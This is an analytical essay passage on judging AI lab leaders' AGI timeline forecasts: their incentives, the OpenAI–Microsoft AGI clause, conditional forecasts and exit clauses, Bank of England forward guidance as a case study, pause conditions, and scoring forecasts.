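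A lab leader has no vote in a legislature, so giving a date at a hearing is one of the few ways the leader can affect the law. Inside the company, the same leader can make the decision directly and has less reason to state a date other than the one they believe. The Fed evidence is too mixed to justify applying a fixed correction to the dates leaders give legislators, but it is a reason to ask whether the company's own plans use the same date.

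### Shading for reputation

Forecasters may shade their numbers even when they can't affect the outcome and don't care what anyone does about it. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models people who only want to look good at forecasting. Suppose outsiders expect a system in 2034, and a leader has private evidence that points to 2028. If the two sources are equally reliable, the honest forecast is the average, 2031.

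Listeners who trust the leader can infer from a forecast of 2031 that the leader's private evidence pointed to 2028. But the leader's best guess is that the event will happen in 2031, which would make that evidence look three years off. To seem better informed, the leader would pretend that the evidence pointed to 2031 by forecasting a date halfway between 2031 and 2034. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that listeners eventually recognize this and stop taking the forecasts literally. The forecasts end up vaguer than honest ones would be, though not biased in either direction.

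Competition has the opposite effect. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, a forecaster gains by making an unusual forecast, because fewer people will share the credit if it comes true. The leader in the example would then name a date earlier than 2031. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of real forecasters whose errors fit this pattern of exaggeration.

The contest model seems to describe AI leaders better, since they compete for attention and would be celebrated for being first to name the right year. In both models, however, listeners learn the outcome and judge the forecaster by it. When the outcome is years away, a leader's current reputation depends more on whether the forecast sounds well informed than on whether it turns out to be right.

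### What a laboratory leader stands to gain

Most motives could push a leader's date in either direction.

| Motive | Reason to give an earlier date | Reason to give a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Investors pay more for a company close to a breakthrough | A missed date makes the next round harder |
| Recruiting | Researchers want to be there when it happens | New staff want time to contribute |
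| Warning the public | A near date gets attention | A false alarm weakens the next warning |
| Shaping regulation | Legislators may act quickly, perhaps on rules the company prefers | Legislators may see no need for rules yet |
| Avoiding blame | Nobody can say that the company gave no warning | The company is less likely to miss the date |

The balance varies from leader to leader. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the journalist Kevin Roose's account of three of them. Roose portrays Amodei as seeing himself as building something like the atomic bomb and having to get there before more reckless people do, which would give him reasons both to warn and to hurry. He portrays Altman as a gifted salesman and Hassabis as a scientist in a race he never wanted. These are one journalist's sketches as condensed by another, and even accurate sketches would suggest only which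 way a leader might shade a number, not by how much.

Leaders may exaggerate because a forecast can bring in money before anyone can check it, and US securities law gives companies some protection for forward-looking statements. Hassabis has said that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. VandeHei reports that many former colleagues accuse Altman of telling different people different things, as one would expect if the gap between the number he states and the one he believes changed with his audience.

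The planning fallacy can also produce early dates without any dishonesty. Buehler's students had no commercial reason to predict early dates, yet they finished their theses weeks later than they had predicted. People who think AGI is near are also more likely to found or join a laboratory trying to build it, so its leaders would give earlier dates than other experts even if everyone were honest. Hassabis traces his timeline back to 2010, long before he had his current investors or rivals to impress. Even VandeHei's unflattering portrait of Altman credits him with an "unshakable belief" in scaling, the idea that bigger models trained on more computing power will keep improving.

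The two cases are compatible. In the model above, a leader adds b/2 to a sincere belief, so a leader who believes 40% can still say 60%. There is fairly good evidence that leaders sincerely think AGI is close, but weaker evidence that they believe the particular year or percentage they state, because they can shade those figures without abandoning the general view.

### Bets and spending plans

Exaggeration can cost a leader money in a real bet. If a leader stakes $30,000 to win $70,000 should the event happen by the end of 2029, the bet breaks even at a probability of 30%, so accepting it suggests that the leader thinks the probability is at least that high. But $30,000 is little money for many chief executives, and the publicity could be worth more to them than the stake. A bet is better evidence of what a leader believes when losing the money would hurt and nobody else knows about the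 bet.

A leader's refusal to bet is little evidence of what they believe. The company's lawyers may forbid it, or the leader may dislike gambling. A leader whose wealth is mostly in company shares already stands to gain if the company succeeds, and might sensibly bet against an early date as insurance. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich may not care much about winning $70,000 afterwards. A leader who can bring the event about, or has a say in whether it counts, is a poor partner for a bet on it.

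Spending plans involve far larger sums. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that OpenAI had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing services. The contract is strong evidence that OpenAI expected to need enormous computing power and to be able to pay for it. It is weaker evidence about when OpenAI expected AGI, because OpenAI can use the same computers to serve customers of its existing products.

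Heavy spending does not imply a high probability either. If success would pay back twenty times the cost, a project is worth funding at any probability above 5%. Investors also bear much of the loss if the plan fails. An interviewer can learn more from spending choices that make sense only if the event comes early, such as paying extra to open a data centre a year sooner, and can ask what date the company assumed when it made them.

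### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. According to documents reported in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A forecast of when OpenAI would meet this test would have depended partly on its expected sales.

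The October 2025 revision left it to OpenAI to declare AGI but required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. According to Microsoft's announcement, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. An outside judge was useful because this arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI. It evidently thought AGI before 2032 was possible enough to negotiate about, though it may not have expected it.

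OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract again in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's revenue-share payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

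Giving up the clause does not by itself show that OpenAI no longer expected AGI before 2030, even though an early declaration could have ended the payments. In principle, the price at which a company gives up such a clause can indicate how likely it thought verification was. Suppose verification by the end of 2027 would have saved OpenAI $10 billion, and OpenAI gave up the clause for concessions worth $2 billion to it. If it bargained freely and had no other reason to drop the clause, it must have put the chance of verification by then at 20% or less.

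However, the companies changed many terms at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the clause alone was worth. OpenAI gained the cap and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider, while Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid a lawsuit over the meaning of AGI, or to have simpler accounts to show investors. And the contract depended on a panel's verdict, which a leader might expect to come years after the technology, or never.

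### Private messages and sworn testimony

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in spring 2026 made public much of what AI leaders had said in private. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the evidence included text messages, emails and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A forecast date in a private journal would be valuable because the writer had no investor or voter to persuade, and an old message can't have been written with later events in mind.

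Emails between founders are less reliable than a journal, because colleagues also try to persuade one another. Lawyers then select the messages that help their side. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers used private messages to portray Musk as hungry for power, and that Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI. An early argument about who would control AGI suggests that the founders took the prospect seriously, although people fight over other valuable companies too. The argument doesn't show when any of them expected AGI, and messages from OpenAI's first years can't show what Altman now believes about 2028.

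Oaths deter lies about the past, since a document or another witness may contradict the speaker. They deter dishonest forecasts much less, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did not believe the prediction when making it. Musk testified that he expected AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as next year, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). "As soon as" gives the earliest date but no probability. A near date also served Musk's interests in two ways. It made control of OpenAI seem more urgent to the jury, and it made the prospects of xAI, a competing laboratory he owned, look better.

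Cross-examination can test a leader's general honesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited testimony about Altman from several former OpenAI figures, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, a lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," he replied. Such testimony is a reason to seek supporting evidence for the dates he gives. But the witnesses had quarrelled with him over how he ran the company, and someone can mislead colleagues about management and still be sincere about technology.

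The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The court did not need to decide whether anyone's AGI forecast was sincere. The most useful document for judging that would be a dated internal plan that gives a probability and that the company used to set budgets or hire staff. An interviewer can't demand such a plan as a court can, but can ask the leader what date the board's latest plan assumes and whether they would give the board the same probability.

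## Conditions and exit clauses

The dates in a board's plan and the dates leaders give in public both depend on assumptions, such as a data centre opening on time or no new law stopping a training run. Leaders often mention one or two of these assumptions in public. "By 2029, unless governments step in" may be more informative than "by 2029" if someone could later establish that the forecast had failed. If no one could, the condition may only protect the leader from being proved wrong.

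Suppose a leader says, "70% by the end of 2029, if no government halts training for more than 90 days." This is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if a named condition is met. Anyone can check this condition, because such a halt would be public and its length easy to count. If such a halt occurs, the 70% no longer applies, and the leader was neither right nor wrong.

An exit clause frees the speaker from an estimate or commitment in certain circumstances. For example, a company might promise not to release a model until outside testers approve it, unless a rival releases a comparable one first. If a rival did, the company could release its model without approval but wouldn't have to. Somebody has to decide what counts as comparable, and if the company decides, it can drop the promise whenever it likes.

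An open hedge is wording that no outcome can contradict. The "may" in OpenAI's June statement about March 2028 is one, and "if nothing goes wrong" is another. Something goes wrong in any three-year project, so a leader whose forecast fails can point to that. The leader's doubt may be sincere, but an open hedge doesn't show how large it is. An interviewer can often turn the hedge into a proper condition by asking what might go wrong, how likely that is, and how an outsider would know it had happened.

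### What experts say after a miss

In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracks in real time how experts on world politics react when their conditional forecasts fail. He examines how often they fall back on "belief-system defenses" and how well these work. His research distinguishes seven defences. The table pairs each with an invented example from a leader who gave a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2029.

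| Defence | What the leader might say in 2030 | Would a clause written beforehand rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions did not hold | "I was assuming we'd get the chips" | Yes, unless it named the chips |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the war" | Yes, unless it named war |
| It almost happened | "We were one training run away" | Yes, if the question defines the event |
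| It is only late | "I was off by a year" | Yes, for this deadline |
| Such things are unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI" | No |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too early than too late" | No |
| The unlikely outcome occurred | "I did say 30% against" | No |

Any of these defences may be true, and a war could well delay a data centre by two years. But they are suspicious because people mostly need them after a miss. A leader whose prediction comes true on time seldom admits that luck brought the event forward. A written clause removes this asymmetry because the leader has to choose the acceptable excuses before knowing whether they will need one.

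The excuse that an event is only late is weaker if the leader gave probabilities for several dates. Someone who said 70% by the end of 2029 and 85% by the end of 2031 has already given a 15% chance of arrival in 2030 or 2031. An interviewer can score the two estimates separately, and an arrival in 2030 would count against the 2029 estimate and in favour of the 2031 one.

No clause can rule out the last three defences, but each can be answered. A leader who says that nobody can forecast AI should have given a much wider range. One who claims to have made the right mistake is admitting that they chose the number for some purpose besides accuracy, which is useful to know before the next interview. One who points to the other 30% may be right, but only a longer record of forecasts can test that.

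### Turning a conditional forecast into a total

A listener who wants to know how likely the event is, whatever happens, needs three numbers from the leader. Suppose these are a 70% chance of the event by the end of 2029 if there is no pause in AI development, a 20% chance if there is one, and a 60% chance of no pause. The total is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is:

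P(event) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

A headline that gave only the 70% would overstate the leader's belief by 20 points. If the leader gives the 70% and the 60% but not the 20%, the total could be anything from 42%, if a pause made the event impossible, to 82%, if a pause made it certain. A pause is unlikely to speed things up, so 70% is a more sensible upper limit. That still leaves a gap of 28 points, which the interviewer could close by asking how likely the event is if there is a pause.

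The total also depends on a political forecast, which the leader may not be especially good at making. In this example, each ten-point change in the chance of a pause changes the total by five points. A listener who trusts the leader on technology but not on politics can keep the leader's 70% and 20% estimates and use someone else's probability for a pause.

Legislators considering whether to order a pause may want the separate figures more than the total. The difference between 70% and 20% does not exactly measure what a pause would achieve, because the reasons for a pause can also affect the forecast. Governments and companies are more likely to stop training when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so a world without a pause is more likely to be one in which progress was slow anyway.

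Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, there is a 40% chance of no pause, and a 90% chance of the event if there is no pause. With slow progress, these chances are 80% and 60%. The overall chance of no pause is then 60%, as before, with 20 points from fast progress and 40 from slow, so the chance of the event given no pause is (20 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6)/60, or 70%. But if a law made pauses impossible, fast and slow progress would still be equally likely, and the chance of the event would be 75%. An interviewer should therefore specify whether the question assumes that nobody happens to pause or that nobody can.

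### A panel's median of 2050

Published forecasts often contain a condition that readers miss. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about AGI. The event they forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

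The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did happen before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading above these results mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and a reader who stops there will think experts give even odds of it happening by that year.

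The 50% applies only if the event happens this century, which has an estimated probability of 80%. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional probability.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | In total |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The total reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median year of 2047 and also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so their total for 2047 is 40% as well.

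These totals are only approximate, because the person who gives a panel's median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the next. For example, in a panel of three, Ana gives a 60% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Ben's figures are 80% and 90%, and Carla's are 95% and 30%. The panel's medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But their individual totals for 2050 are 30%, 72% and 28.5%, with a median of 30%. The Institute could calculate the exact figure by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median. The problem doesn't arise with a single leader.

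### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013, the Bank of England attached explicit conditions to a statement about its own future behaviour and forecast when the main condition would be met. Events over the next six months tested both the conditions and the forecast. Bank Rate, the Bank's official interest rate, was 0.5%. Unemployment was 7.8% in the three months to May, and the economy would need about 750,000 more jobs to bring it down to 7%, according to a calculation in City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*.

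The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise Bank Rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) calls this figure a "threshold" and not a "trigger", because reaching it would lead the committee to reconsider the rate, not automatically raise it. The Bank chose unemployment partly because the figures are widely understood and seldom revised much, which are both useful in a condition of this kind.

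The announcement also had three exit clauses, which the Bank called "knockouts". If any of them applied, the link between interest rates and unemployment would end, again without any presumption that rates would rise.

| Knockout | Who would judge it | How well outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation 18 to 24 months ahead is more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher | The Monetary Policy Committee, by averaging probabilities for the relevant quarters | Fairly well, against other forecasts |
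| Medium-term inflation expectations are no longer "sufficiently well anchored" | The Monetary Policy Committee, using a range of outside indicators | Poorly, because there was no number |
| Low rates pose a significant threat to financial stability that regulators cannot otherwise contain | The Financial Policy Committee, a separate body at the Bank | Only by waiting for its public judgement |

That December, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, tried to check the knockouts. OBR (2013) forecast inflation of 2.3% at the relevant horizon, below the 2.5% threshold. For the expectations clause, it could only report its assumption that expectations would remain well anchored. Outsiders could compare the numerical clause with their own forecasts, even though the Bank was judging that clause by its own forecast.

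The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) also gave the committee's view that unemployment was as likely to reach the 7% threshold before the end of the forecast period, in mid-2016, as after it. The report included a chart of the cumulative probability for every quarter, the kind of curve that an interviewer tries to get from a leader. It identified productivity as the main uncertainty. Unemployment would fall slowly if workers became more productive as the economy recovered, because firms could expand without hiring many people, and would fall fast if productivity stayed weak.

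Many readers treated the even odds as a firmer forecast. The economics blog Mainly Macro (2013) took the Bank to mean that it did not expect unemployment to fall below 7% before mid-2016, and called this "a forecast of interest rates of sorts". The blog also noted that the Bank had not committed to raising rates once unemployment fell below 7%.

The expected date then moved quickly.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When unemployment would reach 7% |
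|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Bank of England | Even odds by mid-2016 |
| November 2013 | Bank of England | 40% by the end of 2014, over 50% by the third quarter of 2015 |
| December 2013 | OBR | Second quarter of 2015 |
| February 2014 | Bank of England | Probably by spring 2014 |

Even with published probabilities, readers could easily misjudge how far the forecast had moved. City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported in November that the Bank had brought its date forward by 18 months, from summer 2016 to the end of 2014. But this compared an old date with a 50% chance to a new date with a 40% chance. The Independent's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast for UK economy* compared dates with the same probability and reported a nine-month move, from the second quarter of 2016 to the third quarter of 2015.

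The Independent also reported that the Bank's central forecast still had unemployment at 7.1% at the end of 2016. That forecast can be consistent with better-than-even odds of reaching 7% more than a year earlier, because the rate could dip to 7% and then rise again. A question about whether something will have happened by a date can get a higher probability than one about whether it will be true on that date.

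Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, six months after the announcement and more than two years before the date the Bank had given even odds. The Bank acknowledged in the overview of its February report, which beSpacific's *Bank of England* (2014) reproduces, that unemployment had fallen "much more rapidly than expected". Employment had grown strongly without any material improvement in productivity, the possibility the Bank had described in August. The guidance lapsed because unemployment reached the threshold, as the Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) confirmed. None of the three knockouts had ended it earlier.

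In February 2014 the committee still thought the economy had room to grow before rates needed to rise, so it replaced the threshold with new guidance. *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* (Johnstone, 2014) reported that the committee would set rates to use up all the economy's spare capacity within two to three years, and that analysts found the policy confusing. The Bank estimated spare capacity at 1–1.5% of GDP. *The MPC* (Pearson, 2014), an economics teaching blog, rightly called the new guidance vaguer. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but economists disagree about how much spare capacity there is. The Bank was also basing its decisions on its own estimate.

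The August forecast that unemployment would stay above 7% until 2016 was badly wrong, but the Bank kept its promise not to raise Bank Rate before unemployment reached 7%. It first raised the rate in November 2017, long after unemployment had reached that level. Someone scoring the Bank should therefore score the forecast and the promise separately. Anyone who took the guidance to mean that borrowing would stay cheap until 2016 was right, though not for the reason the Bank gave.

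David Miles, a member of the committee, reviewed the episode that November in *What is the right amount of guidance?* (Miles, 2014), which described the guidance as a conditional rule and "absolutely not an unconditional commitment". He then read out headlines that had presented it as unconditional. The Economist had called it "in effect, a promise to keep rates low for a long time". Others noticed that it was not a promise and complained that the Bank was being evasive. Precise conditions evidently don't protect a speaker from being misread or accused of evasion, but they let a careful reader establish who is right.

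### When an exit clause improves a promise

Miles also estimated how far off a firm promise could have been. He simulated 1,000 possible futures for the British economy and assumed that the Bank had committed at the start to the median path for interest rates. After four years, there was about a 10% chance that the rate would be at least 2.5 percentage points too low, and about a 10% chance that it would be at least 2 points too high. His model was very simple, with three roughly calibrated equations, but it illustrates why an institution that can't predict its circumstances might refuse to promise a fixed path.

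A promise can also be too weak to have any effect. *Forward guidance with an escape clause* (Florez-Jimenez and Parra-Polania, 2014) models the balance between these two dangers in an economy that lasts two periods. In the first, a slump is so severe that the central bank would like to cut its interest rate below the lowest possible level. Since it can't, it uses Odyssean guidance. It encourages spending by promising an unusually low rate for the second period, when the economy will be recovering.

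The drawback comes in the second period, when the promised rate will be much too low if the recovery is strong. With an escape clause, the bank also announces a threshold for the strength of the recovery, above which it may abandon the promised rate and set whatever rate is best at the time. The bank chooses the promised rate and the threshold together to minimise the expected damage over both periods, which the model measures by the squares of inflation and of the gap between actual and normal output.

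Under their assumptions, among slumps that push the rate to its floor, an unconditional promise is better than no promise only in the worst 16%, while a promise with an escape clause is better than no promise in all of them. The best clause depends on how bad the slump is.

| Severity of the slump | Chance that the bank keeps its promise | Reduction in damage compared with no promise |
|---|---|---|
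| Barely reaches the floor | 5% | 5% |
| Severe | 62% | 43% |
| So extreme that only one period in 1,000 is worse | 83% | 51% |

In a mild slump, the bank has little to gain from a promise, so the best one has a clause that releases it 95% of the time. As the slump gets worse, the bank should make the clause harder to use, but even in the most extreme case in the table it keeps a 17% chance of being released. The exact figures deserve caution because Florez-Jimenez and Parra-Polania published this version to correct numerical errors in an earlier one, and some of their conclusions changed.

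Their model also assumes that everyone believes the announcement and that the bank will use the clause only when the recovery really exceeds the threshold. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) deals with the temptation to use such a clause too often. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Lohmann proves that the best penalty is above zero but finite. Without a penalty, the government would overrule the banker constantly and nobody would expect low inflation, but if overruling were impossible, the country would have no way to respond to a disaster. Under the best penalty, the banker acts independently in ordinary times and gives way in extreme ones to avoid being overruled.

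The Bank of England's guidance fits these models only loosely, although Florez-Jimenez and Parra-Polania cite it as an example of an escape clause. They model Odyssean guidance, and Miles denied that the Bank was giving any. British inflation was already above target, and he wrote that the last thing the committee wanted was for people to expect even higher inflation later. The Bank's clauses were therefore attached to a description of its intentions rather than a commitment, so we can't use the models to judge how much the clauses helped.

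The models apply more directly to an AI laboratory's promises. A company that promises to stop training if its safeguards are inadequate also accepts a burden later for a benefit now, since the public, regulators and rivals may behave differently if they believe the promise. An exit clause for extreme circumstances may make such a promise more credible, because few people believe a company would keep it in all circumstances. But the clause needs a trigger that the company doesn't control, or a requirement that discourages its use, such as having to convince an outside board.

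### Forecasts that assume full speed

AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Since August 2026, the group has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as more informative than trying to account for how likely various slowdowns are.

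The group also admits in the update that its earlier forecasts were ambiguous. Its supplementary materials had implied that members were allowing for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. If one member's forecast allowed for a slowdown and another's did not, part of the difference between them may have had nothing to do with technology. The same problem would affect comparisons between old and new AI Futures forecasts.

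The new condition makes the forecasts easier to compare but harder to use as predictions. Brendan, one of the three forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered from the model's 70% because that seemed too confident. Suppose a reader accepts his 60% if there is no substantial slowdown, but thinks a slowdown is 50% likely and would reduce the chance of an automated coder by that date to 40%. The reader's overall forecast is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%.

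It is also nearly impossible to establish whether progress was as fast as technically feasible. Companies could always have spent more, hired more people or skipped a safety test. If January 2030 arrives without an automated coder, the group could fairly argue that the condition never held, and its forecast, taken literally, would then have predicted nothing. AI Futures does score its predictions in another way, by estimating that progress is running at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. That estimate at least lets readers see where the group has been wrong. The group could add a practical test for the conditional forecasts, such as counting the condition as met unless the leading company loses more than three months to pauses.

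### Which pauses would count

Several events in the summer of 2026 were possible triggers. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

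Leaders who had made forecasts conditional on "no pause" could have argued about all of these. The table applies three possible wordings of that condition to OpenAI's pauses.

| Condition | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| "No pause in training" | Broken, unless a pause in one kind of training doesn't count | Broken |
| "No company stops all training for more than 30 days" | Holds | Depends on what stopped and when it resumes |
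| "No government orders a pause" | Holds | Holds |

The loosest wording would excuse a leader from a forecast for the end of 2029 after a two-week pause, even though so short a pause should hardly affect that forecast. The last wording is clear but leaves out voluntary pauses by companies, which are the kind that happened. The middle wording is probably closest to what most people mean by a pause, but someone still has to decide whether a company that keeps training small models has stopped.

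Leaders can also make a forecast conditional on their own company's decisions. If OpenAI's head forecast a system by March 2028 on condition that OpenAI didn't pause, OpenAI could void the forecast by pausing. Such a condition need not be dishonest, and no sensible company would stop its research to avoid a missed prediction. But an interviewer should ask how likely a pause is instead of letting the leader assume there won't be one.

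In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

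A reasonable argument for the new condition is that if a company pauses while an equally capable rival carries on, the world may be no safer, and the company loses its influence over what happens next. The models of escape clauses would support an exit in such a case. But a "significant" lead could mean two months or a year, and a company's estimate of its lead depends partly on how well it can guess what rivals have not yet released. If Anthropic is the judge, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the condition for a pause ever held.

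Forecasters who had counted on the old pledge when estimating the chance of a pause should have lowered that estimate in February. If a pause would delay AGI, they should also have slightly raised their probability of AGI by any given date, even though the change to the pledge is not evidence about the technology. A commitment that a company can rewrite should get some weight in a forecast, but less than one the company can't drop without an outsider's consent.

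### Safe-harbour law

US securities law contains an exit clause for forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" that protects companies from some private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as projections and plans. The protection applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about important factors that could change the result. It also applies if the investors suing can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. An executive who gives a date aloud can rely on written warnings, as long as the executive tells listeners where to find them.

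The safe harbour covers companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent. It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a private laboratory preparing to go public can't use it for the dates in its prospectus. Under a similar doctrine developed by the courts, sufficiently specific warnings can defeat a claim, which gives the laboratory some protection. But it has more reason than an established public company to be careful about what its leader says.

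OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, so its warnings to investors were not public at the time. A company must publish such a filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI had earlier advised investors in its for-profit arm to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. That warning was about returns and gave no probability or date for AGI.

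Lawyers write risk warnings to cover as many outcomes as possible. A company can legally warn that it may never build AGI while its leader privately expects it by 2028. An interviewer can still use the warnings as a list of what could go wrong, and ask the leader to choose the two or three most likely to delay AGI and put a probability on each.

### How voided forecasts distort a record

When a forecast's condition isn't met, the usual practice is to void the forecast, which means leaving it out of the forecaster's score. This is fair if the rule applies whether or not the event happened, but voiding only the wrong forecasts makes the forecaster look more accurate than they are.

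Suppose a leader makes ten forecasts at 70%, and five of the events happen. The leader looks overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.29 (lower is better). The leader then argues that unforeseen circumstances excuse three of the five misses. Dropping those three leaves seven forecasts, of which five came true, or 71%. The leader now looks almost perfectly calibrated, and the score improves to 0.20. This can happen even when every outcome is reported truthfully and each excuse sounds reasonable by itself.

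Voiding forecasts whose conditions fail leaves fewer to judge, even when it is done honestly. If a leader attaches five conditions to a forecast, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five will hold is only 59%. The other 41% of the time, the forecast is void and makes no prediction. Anyone who publishes a leader's record should therefore give the number of voided forecasts and show the score with and without them.

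Asking for probabilities on both sides of the condition avoids most of the loss, because one of them will always apply. Suppose a leader gives the event a 70% chance without a pause and a 20% chance with one, and puts the chance of a pause at 40%. If a pause begins in 2028 and the event doesn't happen by the deadline, the 70% forecast isn't scored, but the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. The 40% forecast gets a score of 0.36, so the record includes the political forecast as well as the technical one.

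### Writing the clause

A usable clause needs a trigger that two people with opposite interests would recognise, such as "more than 90 days" rather than "a major disruption". The trigger should also be large enough to affect the forecast, which the interviewer can check by asking how much the probability would change. If the answer is five percentage points or less, the leader should leave the condition out and allow for it in the overall probability.

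Someone other than the leader should judge whether the trigger has occurred. The model question already has a panel of three for settling disputes, and the same panel can do this.

The clause also needs a deadline for invoking it. Without one, the leader can wait to see whether the event happens and cancel the forecast only if it doesn't. A leader who believes a pause has invalidated the forecast should be willing to say so within a month, while the outcome is still uncertain.

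Finally, the leader should give a probability for the trigger. Without it, nobody can calculate the total, and the leader can present a likely event as a remote one. If the leader thinks a pause is 40% likely, the forecast excludes a large part of the future. The clause below could accompany the model question and uses the probabilities from the worked example. Neither of OpenAI's pauses alone would trigger it.

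> My probability of 70% applies if there is no pause before the event or 31 December 2029, whichever comes first. A pause means that, for more than 90 days in a row, at least three of the five AI developers with the most computing power train no new models because of a law, a government order or their own decision. The panel named in the question decides whether this has happened. Either of us may ask it to rule, in writing, within 30 days of the 91st day, and by 31 December 2029 at the latest. If neither of us asks in time, my 70% stands. If the panel finds there was a pause, my probability is 20%. I think there is a 40% chance of a pause, which makes my overall probability 50%.

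## What public confirmation does to an estimate

A leader might fully accept that clause in private and still refuse to repeat the 70% on camera. Public confirmation means that a speaker says on the record, under their own name, that an estimate is theirs. It could make the estimate more accurate, because people may think harder when others will judge them, or less accurate, because they may say what the audience wants to hear. It could also bring the event forward, if the leader then pushes harder to meet the date. The effects on accuracy and delivery are separate questions, because a public statement could improve one and worsen the other.

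### Spoken and anonymous predictions

*The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone, 2006) provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. Its 85 participants predicted how long a task would take them. Some gave their predictions aloud to an experimenter they already knew, and the others answered anonymously. The spoken predictions were too optimistic, as such predictions usually are, but the anonymous ones were not. The spoken predictions were also less closely correlated with the actual times.

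The loss of correlation is the more serious problem. If every public date were a year too early, a listener could add a year and recover what the speaker believed. No fixed correction can repair a weaker correlation, because the predictions are then less useful for telling who will finish soon from who will finish late.

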